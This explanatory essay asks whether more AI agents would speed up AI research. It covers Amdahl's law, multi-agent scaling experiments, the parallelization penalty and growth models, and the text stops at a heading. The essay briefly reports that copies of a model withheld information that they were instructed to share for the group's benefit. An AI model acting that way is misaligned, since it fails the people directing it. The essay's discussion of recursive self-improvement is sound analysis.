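# Whether more AI agents would speed up AI progress, and what limits the gains

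## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build large language models now use them to help build the next ones. This work is AI research and development, or AI R&D, which Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) define in *When AI Builds AI* as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". It includes collecting data, devising training procedures, writing and debugging code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The idea that machines might take over this work goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than a person.

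Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic published the count on 17 September. Whether more agents, say 300,000, would make AI improve faster depends on what an agent does, what "more" and "faster" mean, and what else research needs.

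### Agents, harnesses and teams

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a task that shows the difference. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

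In a typical run of this kind, the model receives the instructions and the training code as text. It writes a change to one file, such as a replacement for a slow loop. A program outside the model applies the change, launches the training run, times it, and adds the timing and any error messages to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another change, and the process repeats until the time or the budget runs out. The outside program is called the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the tools, the memory, the standing instructions and the loop. Without it, the model could propose changes to the training script but couldn't test whether they made it faster.

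Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times on this test in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against taking the 52 at face value, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and does not measure a speed-up of real training.

An agent team is several agents working on one goal under some rule for dividing, sharing and combining their work. In April 2026, Anthropic ran one on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with other agents running in parallel. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers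 closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The 800 hours also add up all the agents' time, so the figure alone does not show what the team added over one agent working for longer.

### What "more agents" can mean

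The question here is about what happens when a company runs more copies of the same model, in the same harness, at once. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel around the clock, as long as there is computing power for them. Three other changes often happen at the same time as an increase in copies, and people then credit their effects to the number of agents.

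Running more copies of an agent is different from running one copy faster. Ten copies and a single copy running ten times faster take the same number of steps in an hour, but the fast copy can use the result of each step to choose the next. Ten copies working in parallel can do that only to the extent that they wait for one another. This matters a good deal in the code-timing task, where each edit responds to the last measurement.

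Another is the quality of the model. The test stayed the same while the model changed, so the rise from 3 times to 52 times is evidence about the effect of better models and very little evidence about the effect of using more of them.

Harnesses also improve. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Some observers attribute this to the models' limited intelligence, while others blame the software tooling and expect the problem to disappear once the tooling improves. If the second group is right, better tooling will make performance jump without any change in the model or the number of copies.

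In company data, the number of AI copies and the quality of the models change at the same time. Mint reports that the share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic was also adopting better models during those months, so we can't tell from the rise how much extra copies contributed.

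### What "faster" can mean

Measuring the speed of AI progress requires a scale that stays useful as models improve, and a single benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) does not stay useful for long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each new test, and that their scores are not comparable with scores on the harder test that replaces it, so the scores cannot form a long trend line.

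A capability index gets round this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. If models that score 90% on one test score only 20% on another, the second test is harder, and a statistical fit to many such comparisons can place all the tests and models on a single scale. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. The points have no natural unit, but they are useful for comparing gains between periods. They are a poor guide to how useful a model is at work. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts, language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

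Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score rises 10 points a year.

- A better harness adds 10 points once, after which the score climbs at 10 a year as before. The level is higher and the rate is the same.
- Agents raise the climb to 20 points a year, and it stays there. The rate is higher.
- The climb goes from 10 points a year to 20, then 40, then 80. The rate keeps rising, and this is the case that people have in mind when they talk of an intelligence explosion.

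An increase in the rate of AI progress, even a large one, does not show that the rate will keep rising. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, and dates the change to April 2024. Reasoning models appeared and developers began using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at roughly the same time, so new training methods may explain the increase without any contribution from agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

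### The argument for acceleration

The case for expecting more agents to speed up AI progress needs five premises.

1. Agents can do research work.
2. More agents do more useful work, and do not merely repeat each other's results or add errors for others to clean up.
3. Research can be divided among them, so that a large part of it happens at the same time.
4. No other input binds: nothing that research needs besides agents runs short.
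5. The gains build on themselves, because better AI makes better agents, which improve AI further.

If the first four are true, the rate of progress is higher. The rate keeps rising only if the fifth is true and the gains are large enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

The best-known picture behind the argument is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision* quotes him as saying that the computers used to train a model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, that each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would. Fortune (2026) reports that in a January 2026 essay Amodei expected computing clusters large enough for this by about 2027. Because the copies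 he describes are geniuses and work faster than humans, someone could accept the whole picture and still doubt that more copies of today's agents would do much. He also likens the way copies would work together to human collaboration, and large human organisations lose a lot to coordination.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, applies this expectation to AI research itself. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", and he estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

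In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, expects the effective staff of each leading AI company to grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents. He asks readers to grant that AI research consists largely of optimising software, testing experiments and building interfaces; that much of this reduces to software engineering; that models are reaching high levels of human competence; and that the companies are truthful about their goals and about how much code AI already writes. These assumptions support the first premise but do not settle the other four, and Ball leaves the size of the effect open. The bearish view he describes is that returns diminish, so each tenfold increase in computing power brings a smaller gain in reliability. The bullish view is based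 on easy improvements that remain to be made, and on Amodei's estimate that human-led research already makes a given amount of computing power about four times as effective each year.

Anthropic's August count was "tens of thousands" of agents. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as "over 30,000". Mint adds that the company's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those 30,000 agents made all of the decisions, each made about one every 80 seconds. Neither count measures how many of the agents or decisions moved research forward.

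Anthropic's strongest argument is that most research happens between big ideas. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at this work. So even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, each person who chooses them can steer far more work than before. Toner and colleagues report a counterargument from a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The tasks that agents have taken over may be unusually easy to specify and assess, in which case automating them quickly brings research to the next obstacle sooner. Both readings fit the data so far, and the workshop's participants could usually explain away evidence against their own side.

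### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a simple formula from computing, shows how much one slow step can limit the speedup of a whole process.

Take a project that lasts one unit of time. Agents speed up a share p of it by a factor s, and the remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as it did before. The faster part now lasts p/s, so the whole project lasts (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

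speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-day project consists of eight days of coding and analysis and two days of waiting for a training run to finish. The share of the time that agents can shorten, p, is then 0.8. If agents do the coding and analysis ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 2.8, a speed-up of about 3.6. If they do it a hundred times faster, the project takes 2.08 days, a speed-up of about 4.8. Even with unlimited agents, the two days of waiting would remain, so the limit is 5, or in general 1/(1 − p).

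| Share sped up (p) | Ten times faster (s = 10) | A hundred times faster (s = 100) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Ten agents give s = 10 only if the work splits ten ways without loss. Research work generally does not, and AI forecasters call the resulting loss the parallelization penalty.

Published figures for p are hard to find, and some that look like p measure something else. The term p refers to a share of the time that the project took before agents arrived, and writing code was only part of that time. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 therefore doesn't give a value for p. Some of that code would also not have existed without Claude, since Anthropic reports that its staff use it for clean-up jobs and exploratory tools that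 nobody would otherwise have made time for.

Estimates differ on how much AI progress gains from faster work. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, where uplift is how many times more work people get done with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate and guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough to double progress. In Amdahl's formula, that guess corresponds to p = 0.625 and a limit of about 2.7 on the overall speedup.

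The formula holds p fixed, but much of the dispute is about whether it stays fixed. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which agents keep taking over more of the work and soon overcome the remaining obstacles. In the table this means moving down the rows, where the last few percentage points raise the limit most. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 20 to 100. In another of their scenarios p stops rising, because agents write code and run experiments but cannot devise new research programmes or operate data centres. In a third, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so people stay central even if progress is very fast. They also describe a "fizzle", in which automation keeps rising but produces too little research to drive further gains. In that case the fifth premise fails, which Amdahl's formula does not cover.

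The slow part can also grow as the fast part speeds up. At Anthropic, agents produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck, meaning a step that limits total output. AI research has five main candidates for bottlenecks.

- Experiments need computing power, and agents that run on the same chips leave less of it for testing ideas.
- Research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and when to drop them, may not improve with numbers, and then a larger workforce mostly runs more experiments that were not worth running.
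- Someone has to check what agents produce, and extra agents add to that pile as well as to the results.
- Models may need large amounts of data on a particular kind of task before they do it well, and more agents do not automatically supply it.
- Chip factories and power grids expand slowly, and a large training run takes time however many agents helped to design it.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to the Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi takes this as a sign that there may be no major obstacle to fully automating AI research. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning about them.

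## What adding agents does to performance on a single task

The second premise of the argument for acceleration is that more agents do more useful work. The most direct way to test this is to give the same task to one agent and to a team, then compare the results. The comparison depends heavily on the computing budget. Some researchers divide a fixed budget among more agents, which shows whether a team uses it better than one agent. Others give each added agent its own budget, which is closer to what a company does when it runs more copies.

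### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, took the fixed-budget approach. The current version of their paper covers 260 configurations. Each combines one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of five ways of organising the agents. (Two benchmarks have only eight models, because Anthropic had retired the ninth.) The five architectures are:

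- **Single agent.** One agent does everything in one loop and keeps one continuous record of what it has done.
- **Independent.** Several agents work in parallel without communicating. A final step joins their outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator agent splits up the task, hands the parts to other agents, checks what comes back and combines it.
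- **Decentralised.** Every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds until they agree.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator runs the team, but the other agents can also message each other to a limited extent.

Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same tools and task prompts. They also matched the total number of steps, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than the single agent. Trials used an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). The paper reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, which is hard to reconcile with an equal budget unless some messages between agents weren't counted toward it. If so, the comparison favored the teams.

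The table gives the share of tasks that single agents completed, averaged over models, and the relative change when a team did the work. On Finance Agent, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% of tasks to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | A less successful team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
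| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

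Across all benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Small differences are also weak evidence, because Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per configuration on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way on each result.

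They then fitted a statistical model to all 260 results to see which factors predicted success. The number of agents had no reliable effect on its own. The full model explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A much simpler model explained 36% using only the capability of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little to predictions of a system's score. The full model was better at ranking architectures. It identified the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks, though, and the model was poor at predicting success rates on a benchmark that was left out of the fitting.

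Other work with equal budgets reaches similar conclusions. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams seem to do better largely because they use more computing, with some important exceptions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment in which two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

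### Why the task matters so much

Kim and colleagues rated Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so complexity can't explain why teams of agents nearly doubled the score on Finance Agent and sharply lowered it on PlanCraft. Judging by the agents' logs, the effect of a team seems to depend on whether the task can be split into parts that agents can do separately.

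A question about a company merger can be split among several agents. One can read the regulatory news while another reads the company's official filings and a third works out the effect on operations, and none needs the others' findings to begin. The orchestrator then combines their results. A single agent has to go through the same sources one after another, and in the logs it went through its steps without covering enough of the material.

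Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the diorite on the crafting grid, and crafting the wall. A centralised team split the task among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting. The first two agents added messages without advancing the task. In longer recipes, each step also changes the inventory, so an agent that plans ahead from an outdated inventory may count on materials that are gone.

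Coordination uses up the token budget even when dividing the task makes sense. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If the 4,800 reasoning tokens are spread evenly over those turns, the single agent has about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110. That leaves the hybrid team few tokens for reasoning on a task like PlanCraft, where most of the effort goes into keeping track of the recipe and inventory.

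The number of turns also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. Doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. They conclude that beyond three or four agents each one has too little of the budget left to reason well. This ceiling depends on the fixed budget. A company that adds computing along with agents still pays for the extra turns, but it doesn't have to starve each agent to do so.

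Kim and colleagues also argue that coordination hurts performance more on tasks with many tools, because each agent has less budget left for using them. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was no longer statistically reliable once they accounted for results from the same benchmark not being independent. Decentralised teams also did slightly better than single agents on Workbench, which has the most tools.

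### When one agent is already good enough

Teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A likely reason is that coordination still takes effort when there is less room for improvement. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time could nearly triple its score, whereas one at 60% can improve by two thirds at most. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark (94%).

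Workbench is an exception, since decentralised teams still gained a little there even though single agents scored 62.9%. PlanCraft fits the rule, but it is also the benchmark where the steps depend most on one another, so its losses don't show which of the two explanations is right. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal principle, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version of their paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026.

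They also tested teams of one to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Decentralised teams of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer, as one would expect if better models need less help.

All nine models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Current models succeed more often on tasks of this kind, so by the paper's 45% rule they should gain less from teams on these benchmarks. But the rule depends on a model's success rate on a given task, and better models can also do some tasks that no earlier model could, though at first with a low success rate. Much of frontier AI research probably consists of such tasks, so the rule is a weak argument against using teams for it.

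### How errors spread

Suppose one of three agents misreads a revenue figure. Independent agents never see each other's work, and the final step only joins their outputs, so the wrong figure goes into the answer. An orchestrator reads all three reports and can notice that two figures don't match.

Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. In the paper, the 17.2 measures the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from the agents' logs. Independent teams failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents (an average of 63% against 53%), and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, describes error amplification as the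 rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which makes it sound as if independent teams get 17 times as many answers wrong.

Teams in which agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on Finance Agent, where the outputs are numbers and easy to compare. Independent teams, whose outputs were joined without checking, made 4.6% more. A majority vote would probably have caught some of those errors, so the result applies more to this way of joining outputs than to parallel work in general. More organisation did not always help. The rate of failures such as misread messages or two agents claiming the same job was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which have more complicated rules for who talks to whom.

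### Copies that repeat each other

If each added agent comes with its own compute, the compute per agent doesn't shrink, but copies of the same model tend to give the same answer for the same reasons.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a paper by Yang, Qu and colleagues listed for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The agents either voted or debated for four rounds. Some teams had identical agents, while others had agents with different personas (one prompt might describe an expert mathematician and another a careful logician), different models, or both.

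Sixteen identical agents answering by vote got 65.3% of the questions right. Two agents that differed in both model and persona got 67.7%, and the best varied team reached 76.9%. Identical teams stopped improving at about four agents and varied teams at about eight.

Yang and colleagues explain this with information theory. Take a question with four equally likely answers, which leaves two bits of uncertainty (two yes-or-no questions would settle it). However many agents discuss the question, what they write can remove at most those two bits. Each agent also counts only for what it adds to the agents before it:

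information from the team = sum of what each output adds, given the earlier ones ≤ uncertainty about the answer, given the question

If the first agent removes one bit of uncertainty and the second repeats its reasoning, the second adds almost nothing, though it costs just as much to run. Yang and colleagues therefore count "effective channels", sources of evidence that don't repeat each other. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the channels are independent, K of them leave at most a fraction (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty, where α is the chance that a new channel supplies a missing piece of evidence. With α at 0.5, one channel leaves at most half the uncertainty, even if sixteen agents make up that channel, while two channels leave at most a quarter and four at most a sixteenth.

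The estimated number of channels is based on how similar the agents' written reasoning was. On a set of school science questions, voting teams of identical agents had about 1.20 effective channels, and the most varied teams had 1.52, still far fewer than one per agent.

The theory's upper limit applies to any source of information, so it doesn't explain why identical agents level off at four. They level off because their outputs are so similar, which is an experimental finding. The limit is also odd for arithmetic, where the question fixes the answer and, strictly speaking, leaves no uncertainty. It makes sense only for a reader who can't work out the answer.

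The experiment tested only three small models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score for identical teams is an average over the three, so part of the mixed team's lead may come from including the strongest one. A weak member can also hurt a team more than its variety helps. When Kim and colleagues mixed models on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the strong model, though decentralised teams did 2 points better.

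Varying only the personas given to copies of one model raised the best voting score from 65.5% to 66.0%, the most discouraging result for a company with thousands of copies of one model. But research agents also differ in the files they have read and the experiments they have run. Those differences may vary their reasoning more than personas do, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Repetition is a particular problem when the agents are meant to produce many different ideas. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (2026) finds that parallel agents often converge on overlapping ideas, while a single agent can see what it has already suggested and avoid repeating it. Better models may not fix this. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger models produce better individual ideas but add less variety with each further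 attempt.

### What it costs to talk

Agents that read each other's work can avoid repeating it, but the reading uses computing power. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (June 2026), Li, Gu and colleagues put one to eight copies of a model in a group chat. Each agent read everything written so far before adding its own message, and after three rounds the first agent wrote the final answer. In this set-up, the number of tokens used grows with the square of the number of agents. Over three rounds, four agents write 12 messages and read earlier messages a total of 66 times. Eight agents write 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times, about four times as often.

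Accuracy rose with the first few agents and then fell. On abstract algebra, one model scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. These scores come from runs in which Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with filler text, because longer conversations might themselves confuse a model. They attribute the decline to redundant messages and conflicting lines of reasoning. In mathematics and logic especially, an agent's wrong step can spoil all the reasoning that follows.

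The study used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, 2024 models that were about two years old when it appeared. The samples were also small. Each subject had 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the rise from two agents to four was six more correct answers out of 51, and the later fall was four fewer. Li and colleagues claim the inverted U only for systems in which at least two team sizes matched or beat a single agent. Teams of the smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did not meet that condition and got worse as they added agents. The general shape is plausible and agrees with the other experiments, but the peak could be at a different team size for current models.

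The quadratic growth comes from having every agent read everything, and other arrangements avoid it. Qian (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, reports that performance follows a logistic curve as agents are added, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Li and colleagues describe the system behind that result as a network in which agents pass information only locally, and say that it scaled to hundreds or thousands of agents. Qian's is the most optimistic academic result on team size.

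Human teams have a version of this problem, which software engineers have known since the 1970s as Brooks's law. Adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers take time to train and the number of pairs who may need to talk, n(n − 1)/2, grows faster than the headcount. Going from 8 people to 32 raises the number of pairs from 28 to 496.

Wu, Liang and Hu looked for the same effect in agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026). Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library management system. The researchers varied only the number of agents, keeping the model, the task descriptions and the roles (product manager, architect, engineer and project manager) the same. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

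Wu and colleagues treat eight agents as the efficient team size based on tokens per agent, which is a poor measure of efficiency. An agent may use fewer tokens because the team is well organised or because it has less to do. Total token use rose with every increase in team size. This part of the study also didn't measure how good the applications were or how long the teams took, so it doesn't test Brooks's law, which is a claim about time.

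In a separate comparison on five applications, a team with a coordinator and specialised roles completed 85.7% of the required functions, while the single-agent baseline, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, completed 82.0%. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the team took 214.5 seconds on average and the baseline took 159.7. On jobs this short, coordinating the team took more time than working in parallel saved.

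Agents also have to share information that others need, and some don't. In an experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed the others' pieces to complete their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%.

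To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 stayed at 15%. The models that withheld information improved with a small reward for sharing, and those that mishandled the procedure did about twice as well with explicit instructions. These failures look fixable with better training and harnesses, but any team will still have to spend some effort reading messages.

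### Large jobs that many agents finished

Some software projects have succeeded with many agents. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days with about 50 agent workflows. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, which turns C programs into instructions a processor can run. They produced about 100,000 lines of code for roughly $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Sixteen agents is well above the four to eight at which performance levels off in most of the experiments.

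Both jobs had parts that agents could do separately. In a port, the original code shows what each piece of the new version has to do, so an agent can translate one piece without waiting for the rest. A compiler has to handle many features of its language, and different agents can work on different features at the same time.

Both also had a test suite before the agents started. An agent could choose a failing test, change the code until it passed, and run the other tests to see whether it had broken anything, without reading messages from fifteen other agents. The tests did much of the checking that an orchestrator does in a centralised team, and the work of running them doesn't grow with the number of pairs of agents.

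The compiler project also shows how quickly the benefit disappears when the parts of a task stop being separate. Building the Linux kernel was one large task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so for a while the extra fifteen didn't help. Carlini got them working in parallel again by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel while the new compiler handled only a random selection of files, so that different agents ran into different bugs. A person had to think of this way of dividing the work, and it relied on a finished compiler that already produced correct output.

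These projects show that a large team of agents can finish such a job in days. They can't show whether the team wrote better code than a single agent would have on the same total budget, since none of them included that comparison. The speed is still a gain, and the fixed-budget experiments mostly don't measure it because they score the share of tasks completed, not the time taken.

None of this measures the progress of a research field. The tasks last from minutes to days, and someone chose each one in advance and decided what counts as success. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are presumably spread over many separate tasks, so most of them avoid the drawbacks of working in one large team. Whether their results add up to faster progress depends on how far a whole research programme can be divided into separate tasks.

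## How far research can be divided among parallel workers

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and floor space can make at least twice as many goods, because it can duplicate everything it did before. Doubling the resources for research may not double its output, because two teams may discover the same algorithm, in which case the second team adds almost nothing. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds an argument about AI on this contrast in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

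Agents working in parallel sometimes repeat each other's work. In one experiment in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), three agents worked on a library that reads XML, a common data format. An adviser agent had proposed a different job for each of them, but the software running the agents withheld the proposals. All three wrote code for the same missing feature, and none of the attempts improved the score. Two other runs showed similar overlap. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three agent "laboratories" that shared their finished papers reached higher accuracy sooner than a single laboratory did, but they cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. Laboratories working at the same time could also test similar ideas before seeing each other's results.

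A toy calculation shows how duplication grows with numbers. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas, and each of N agents picks one at random and works it out. The average number of different ideas they find is

100 × (1 − 0.99^N)

Ten agents find 9.6 ideas, 100 agents find 63, and 1,000 agents find practically all 100. Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies discoveries by 6.6, but going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies them by only 1.6. If someone assigns each agent a different idea in advance, 100 agents are enough to find all of them, and adding more agents doesn't help until new ideas appear, even with perfect coordination.

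Assigning several teams to the same goal can still make sense when any one of them may fail. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled the choice for the US Air Force and favoured parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when the technical advance sought is large. Parallel teams reduce the risk only if they fail for different reasons, which is a problem for identical copies of a model.

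### The parallelization penalty

Growth economists usually fold all these losses into one exponent:

research output = constant × N^λ

Here N is the number of workers and λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much. The lower λ is, the more workers get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

| λ | Output from 100 times as many agents | Increase in agents needed to double output |
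|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 10 times |

The exponent λ applies to the number of workers, not their speed. At λ = 0.5, running 100 times as many agents speeds up research as much as making the existing ones ten times faster.

The formula belongs to a family of models that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Trammell's earlier post, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, describes the puzzle Jones pointed out. An influential 1990 model by Paul Romer made the growth rate proportional to the amount of research, yet research had expanded enormously over a century without growth speeding up. In the models that followed, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so research has to keep expanding to hold growth steady. Long-run growth depends on how fast research effort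 is growing, as Jones (2021) puts it in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Under these models, if a company multiplied its agents by 100 and then stopped adding them, it would see a burst of progress that gradually faded.

Measuring λ is difficult. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a standard version of the model,

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

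where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, α is a constant and β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the growth rate to stay steady, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. A long record of steady growth with ever more researchers can therefore reveal the ratio of β to λ, but not either number by itself. An estimate for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 puts β at 3.1 if λ is 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which has nearly the same ratio and fits the same history about equally well. Yet the first pair implies that 100 times as many researchers speed progress up 100 times at the outset, and the second implies 32 times.

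So the usual values of λ are closer to assumptions than to measurements. This matters less for whether progress would keep accelerating by itself, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out from the ratio, under the name "return to R&D". But the immediate effect of a sudden increase in agents depends on λ alone. Estimating λ by itself would take cases where the number of researchers changed sharply and everything else stayed the same, and such cases are rare. Some AI forecasters treat 0.4 as about the lowest plausible value, apparently based on older studies of software work. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate over an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them.

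λ may not be constant either. In the toy calculation above, the exponent that fits the step from 10 agents to 100 is 0.82, and the one that fits the step from 100 to 1,000 is 0.20. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 then speeds progress up by about 1.7 times, less than half of what λ = 0.3 gives. A penalty estimated from slowly growing human teams could easily be wrong for a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a few years.

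### Trammell's ceiling

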